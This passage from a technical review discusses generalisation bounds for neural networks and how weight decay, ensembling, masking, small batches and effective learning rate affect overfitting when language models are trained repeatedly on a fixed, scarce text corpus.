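Wilson includes benign overfitting among the phenomena that these bounds describe. The bounds have one advantage over the Rademacher complexity of an unrestricted network, which is that they do not penalise a model merely for being able to fit noise, but they do penalise noise that the model has memorised. If one label in ten is wrong at random in a two-class problem, recording the wrong labels takes about 0.47 bits per sample. A function that fits them all contains this information, so the square root stays at about 0.40 or more, however large n is. The formula above therefore cannot guarantee an error below 40%, even if the true error is close to the unavoidable 10%. The bound on interpolators in Gaussian regression is much sharper for memorised noise.

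### The best numerical bounds by 2026

Compression has produced the best numerical guarantees for large networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a 2022 bound of 40.9% on the ImageNet error of MobileViT, a small vision transformer, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing. It also notes that such bounds usually apply to a compressed or randomised version of the network, not the one people use. Lotfi and colleagues argue in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) that compression alone can explain many properties of generalisation.

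Zhang and Louis dispute this. They examined the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues and found that the compressed networks had a large training error, which rose towards their test error as the training set grew, while the complexity term hardly changed. The bound was therefore tight mainly because the compressed network fitted its training data badly, whereas the original puzzle is about networks that fit it almost perfectly. A guarantee for a compressed network also need not apply to the full network. For example, deleting the noise weights from Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier leaves a tiny classifier with an excellent guarantee, but this does not prove that the full classifier generalises.

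Zhang and Louis had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels, which the guess-and-check argument also uses. The bound ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and rose with the error as they corrupted more labels. These results support the view that the architecture favours suitable functions even before training. However, they estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, a model of infinitely wide networks, so the bound cannot reflect the optimiser or the features a network learns.

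More recent work applies compression to language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change that further training makes to an existing model, which takes far fewer bits than compressing the whole model. *Requential Coding* (2026) obtains bounds that improve with model size when the training data is fixed at two billion tokens (pieces of text). The previous best bounds for such models came from storing each weight in 4 bits, and the new bounds beat even an idealised version of that method. Larger models can therefore have better guarantees as well as better predictions, contrary to what counting weights suggests. However, these models were trained in a single pass over their text, so the result does not cover networks that fit a fixed training set exactly.

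## Language models trained repeatedly on a fixed corpus

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3%, and lowering the loss by 0.1 multiplies that probability by about 1.1.

Most pre-training makes one pass over far more tokens than the model has weights. A common rule, named after the language model Chinchilla, is to use about 20 tokens per weight, and developers who want small, cheap models use up to 2,000. Every batch is new to the model, so the training loss on that batch is already an estimate of the test loss, and there is almost no gap between the two. Such training therefore hardly tests whether small norms explain generalisation.

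Repeated training on scarce text is a much better test. A model that has seen a passage ten times can lower its training loss by memorising it. Text also naturally contains label noise, because several words could continue most passages and the corpus records only one. A model that fitted its corpus exactly would give the recorded word a probability of 1, and the same confidence on new text would produce a very high loss whenever the prediction was wrong.

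### Tuned weight decay on 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on 200 million tokens of web text. They chose this setting because the compute spent on pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%. Their largest model has seven weights per token, 140 times the ratio that the Chinchilla rule recommends. However, its 16 layers contain only about 115,000 hidden units, far fewer than the number of tokens.

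They began with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size. For the 300-million-parameter model, extra passes first lowered the validation loss and then raised it. Making the model ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion model did worse than the 600-million one. That comparison is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, because the difference was only about 0.02 and the larger model is wider but has 16 layers instead of 24. However, when every model made four passes, the training loss kept falling with size while the validation loss eventually rose, which does suggest overfitting.

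Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay as well:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Passes through the text | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

With these settings the loss fell steadily with size. It closely followed the formula

3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The estimated limit for very large models is therefore 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 at a weight decay of 0.1. By this formula, the 1.4-billion model is already within about 0.04 of the limit. The estimate extrapolates from only four model sizes, although repeating the fit with three random seeds changed it by at most 0.02.

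A weight decay of 3.2 is less extreme than it looks, because the runs are too short for the usual setting of 0.1 to have much effect. The optimiser AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Eight passes take 6,400 steps, during which η falls gradually from its peak to zero. With a peak of 0.001, decay alone would leave 73% of a weight's initial value at λ = 0.1 and about 0.004% at λ = 3.2.

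Each model size also needs its own weight decay value. When Kim and colleagues used 0.8, the best setting for the smallest model, at every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as model size increased. The convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 had no single best λ either. Kim and colleagues compare the steady fall under tuned decay with the theory of tuned ridge regression.

### Several smaller models instead of one large one

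Although loss falls steadily as a single model grows, averaging several smaller models can make better use of the same number of parameters. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the text, then averaged their output scores. The estimated limit of the loss as the number of models grows is 3.34. Three models, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

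The best settings for a single model differ from those for a member of such an ensemble. Doubling the passes and halving the weight decay lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27, even though each member then overfitted more. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members, so it can partly replace an explicit penalty. Larger members also lower the limit, to an estimated 3.17 when both their size and their number grow. Very small members are a poor choice, since the limit for 150-million-parameter models was worse than 3.43.

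An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but a single small model can be trained to achieve most of its improvement in loss. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the corpus alone. When they instead generated the text with a single 300-million-parameter model whose loss was 3.71, a new model of the same size trained on the mixture reached 3.44. A model trained on that generated text alone had a loss of 4.07.

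A model with 300 million parameters can therefore represent a better function than direct training finds, so its size is not what limits it. The models trained on generated text also used a weight decay of only 0.1, so a large penalty is evidently not the only way to reach a good function from scarce text.

### Random masking as a second regulariser

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect of weight decay with half as much text. Trained on 100 million tokens, a 257-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with a tuned value.

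Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. Most of their apparent advantage over ordinary models came from comparing them with poorly regularised versions of those models. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, while an ordinary model of the same size had a loss of 3.88. With strong decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the true loss, so the two models perform about equally well.

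Xu and colleagues then asked whether random masking could still help an ordinary model with strong weight decay. Their masked-input regularisation adds a second loss at each training step, for predicting the next token from a copy of the text with some tokens hidden. This discourages the model from relying on accidental details of a passage. The method does not change the model's architecture, but each training step takes more compute.

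Masking lowered the loss at every model size with all five random seeds. The average reduction grew from about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. Masking also helped on computer code, with settings tuned only on web text.

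The gains on practical tasks are less certain. The largest was 10.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the model without masking scored 45% there, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### The cost of strong weight decay when text is plentiful

Strong decay has a cost, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured by training hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. They first fitted a formula for the loss after one pass. They then added a penalty for repetition, which in its simplest form is

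P · R · N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens in the corpus. The coefficient P measures how quickly a training procedure overfits.

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 reduced P by a factor of 29. But stronger decay also raised the lowest loss that the model could approach with unlimited fresh text. For a model with 250 million parameters, the fitted formulas give approximately these losses:

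| Weight decay | One pass over 5 billion tokens | 16 passes over 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.88 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.99 | 3.4 |
| 3.0 | 3.57 | 3.7 |

The weakest setting is best in the first case and worst in the second. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that no single value is always best. The best value rises with the compute budget, and it rises sooner when there is less text.

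They checked the formula on larger models, using the model size and number of passes it gave for each compute budget. With 250 million tokens and a weight decay of 0.1, doubling the compute and increasing the model from 700 million to 3 billion parameters left the loss at about 3.14. With a decay of 1.0, doubling the compute and increasing the model from 550 million to 1 billion parameters lowered the loss from 3.08 to 3.01. In the largest check, which used 500 million tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model with the weaker decay had a loss of 2.90, while a model half that size with the stronger decay had a loss of 2.81.

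*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that more repetition requires more weight decay, up to 1.6 for a model with only 30 million parameters. Strong decay therefore helps small models too, if they are trained on the same text enough times.

### Smaller batches reduce the need for decay

Small batches, like explicit penalties, can limit the harm from repeating data. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. The best batch size was about 64 sequences, compared with the 512 to 2,048 common in ordinary pre-training. For the largest model, reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and increased the useful number of passes from 8 to 20.

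Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and Min suggests that this noise acts as implicit regularisation. The loss curves support this. Late in training, models trained with batches of 512 had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than those trained with batches of 64, so incomplete optimisation cannot explain the higher validation loss. Models trained with batches of 16 also overfitted, perhaps because smaller batches allow many more steps.

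With batches of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 was best after one pass and still best after 20. Strong decay mattered more with large batches or scarcer text. The much higher values in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which also used batches of 64, are compatible with these results because their largest model had nearly five times as many weights per token. Small batches can replace some weight decay, but apparently not all of it when text is very scarce.

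The original procedure grouped the same passages together in every pass. Combining documents into new sequences for each pass also helped, lowering the best loss with batches of 512 from 3.124 to 3.064. Data augmentation does something similar for images.

### Weight decay in networks with normalisation layers

In these experiments, overparametrised models overfitted under a weak penalty on the squared weights and improved with size under a strong one. This does not confirm that small norms explain generalisation, because modern language models contain normalisation layers. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a constant changes their norm but leaves the output unchanged.

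This removes the usual reason for expecting weight decay to favour simple functions. If every weight in a network can be rescaled in this way, dividing them all by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged and makes the penalty 100 times smaller. The network can therefore represent any of its functions with a penalty close to zero, so the penalty cannot favour one function over another. The theorem that turns weight decay into a variation norm assumes that the size of the weights affects the output.

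Weight decay can still change the result by changing how training moves. AdamW takes steps of roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient. A step of length 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees, but a vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees. Since only the direction matters here, the quantity that counts is the effective learning rate,

η/‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ is the length of the weights. Shrinking the weights has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

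A rough calculation shows how much faster the network's weights keep changing direction under stronger weight decay. If each step is perpendicular to the weights W and has length s, it adds s² to their squared length, while decay removes a fraction of about 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. The two balance when s/‖W‖ equals √(2ηλ), which is the angle in radians that the weights turn per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, this angle is about 0.8 degrees for λ = 0.1 and 4.6 degrees for λ = 3.2.

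Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this explanation. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with a weight decay of 0.1 and recorded its effective learning rate throughout. They then trained the same model without weight decay, adjusting only the ordinary learning rate to reproduce the recorded values. The weights had different lengths, but the two loss curves differed by only 0.0048 on average. Changing the random seed alone made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016.

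The result also held for optimisers other than AdamW. In 26 comparisons, which included Muon, Signum and models of up to a billion parameters, runs with the same effective learning rate never differed by more than 0.005 on average. Liu and colleagues also let the weights of one model grow faster late in training than they would under weight decay. That model's final loss was lower, so the benefit cannot have come from keeping the weights small.

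Some newer optimisers control the length of the weights directly. Hyperball, for example, resets each weight matrix to a fixed length after every step. Liu and colleagues found that Muon with ordinary weight decay could reproduce the loss curve of Muon with Hyperball when the effective learning rates matched. *MuonGS* (2026) introduces a less rigid form of this control that also removes the need to tune a weight decay coefficient for Muon. Its experiments trained models of 160 and 400 million parameters on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so they do not test training on scarce text.

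### What remains of the norm explanation

Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate at a weight decay of 0.1 and still reached only 3.75. This does not show that decay does more than change the effective learning rate, because tuning the ordinary learning rate does not fully control the effective one. With little decay, steps roughly perpendicular to the weights make them grow in proportion to the learning rate, so doubling η eventually doubles ‖W‖ and hardly changes their ratio. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed when they changed the weight decay, so their comparison also cannot show whether decay has any other effect.

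The effective learning rate may also explain why small batches and strong weight decay can partly replace each other. Small batches make training noisier by making the gradients less exact, and strong weight decay does so by making each step turn the weights further. If so, the explicit penalty works largely by strengthening an implicit form of regularisation.

The results of Liu and colleagues do not yet prove this for repeated text. They concern the loss during pre-training, and Liu and colleagues warn that models with equal loss curves may still differ in their representations or in their performance on other tasks. When they tested removing weight decay directly, the value they removed was 0.1, about a thirtieth of what the largest models needed on scarce text. Rescaling the weights also has some effect on a transformer. In the layer that produces the output scores, larger weights make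 the predictions more confident, and weight decay can limit this directly.

One of Min's experiments suggests that this direct effect exists but is modest. Min used the same matrix to represent the input tokens and to compute the output scores, and compared training with and without weight decay on that matrix. With batches of 64, adding the decay lowered the best loss from 2.971 to 2.946 and increased the best number of passes from 24 to 32. This result is consistent with the idea that limiting weight size reduces overfitting where that size affects the output, but decay on this matrix also changes its effective learning rate.

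These experiments therefore strongly support the claim that regularisation, not the number of weights, determines whether a larger model overfits, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a small norm is the reason. A measure that ignored rescaling that doesn't change the network's output might still explain the results, but the norm of the weights alone cannot. A direct test would repeat Kim and colleagues' runs without weight decay while reproducing the effective learning rate of the runs with a weight decay of 3.2. If the validation losses matched, the size of the weights before normalisation layers would have no separate role in preventing overfitting.
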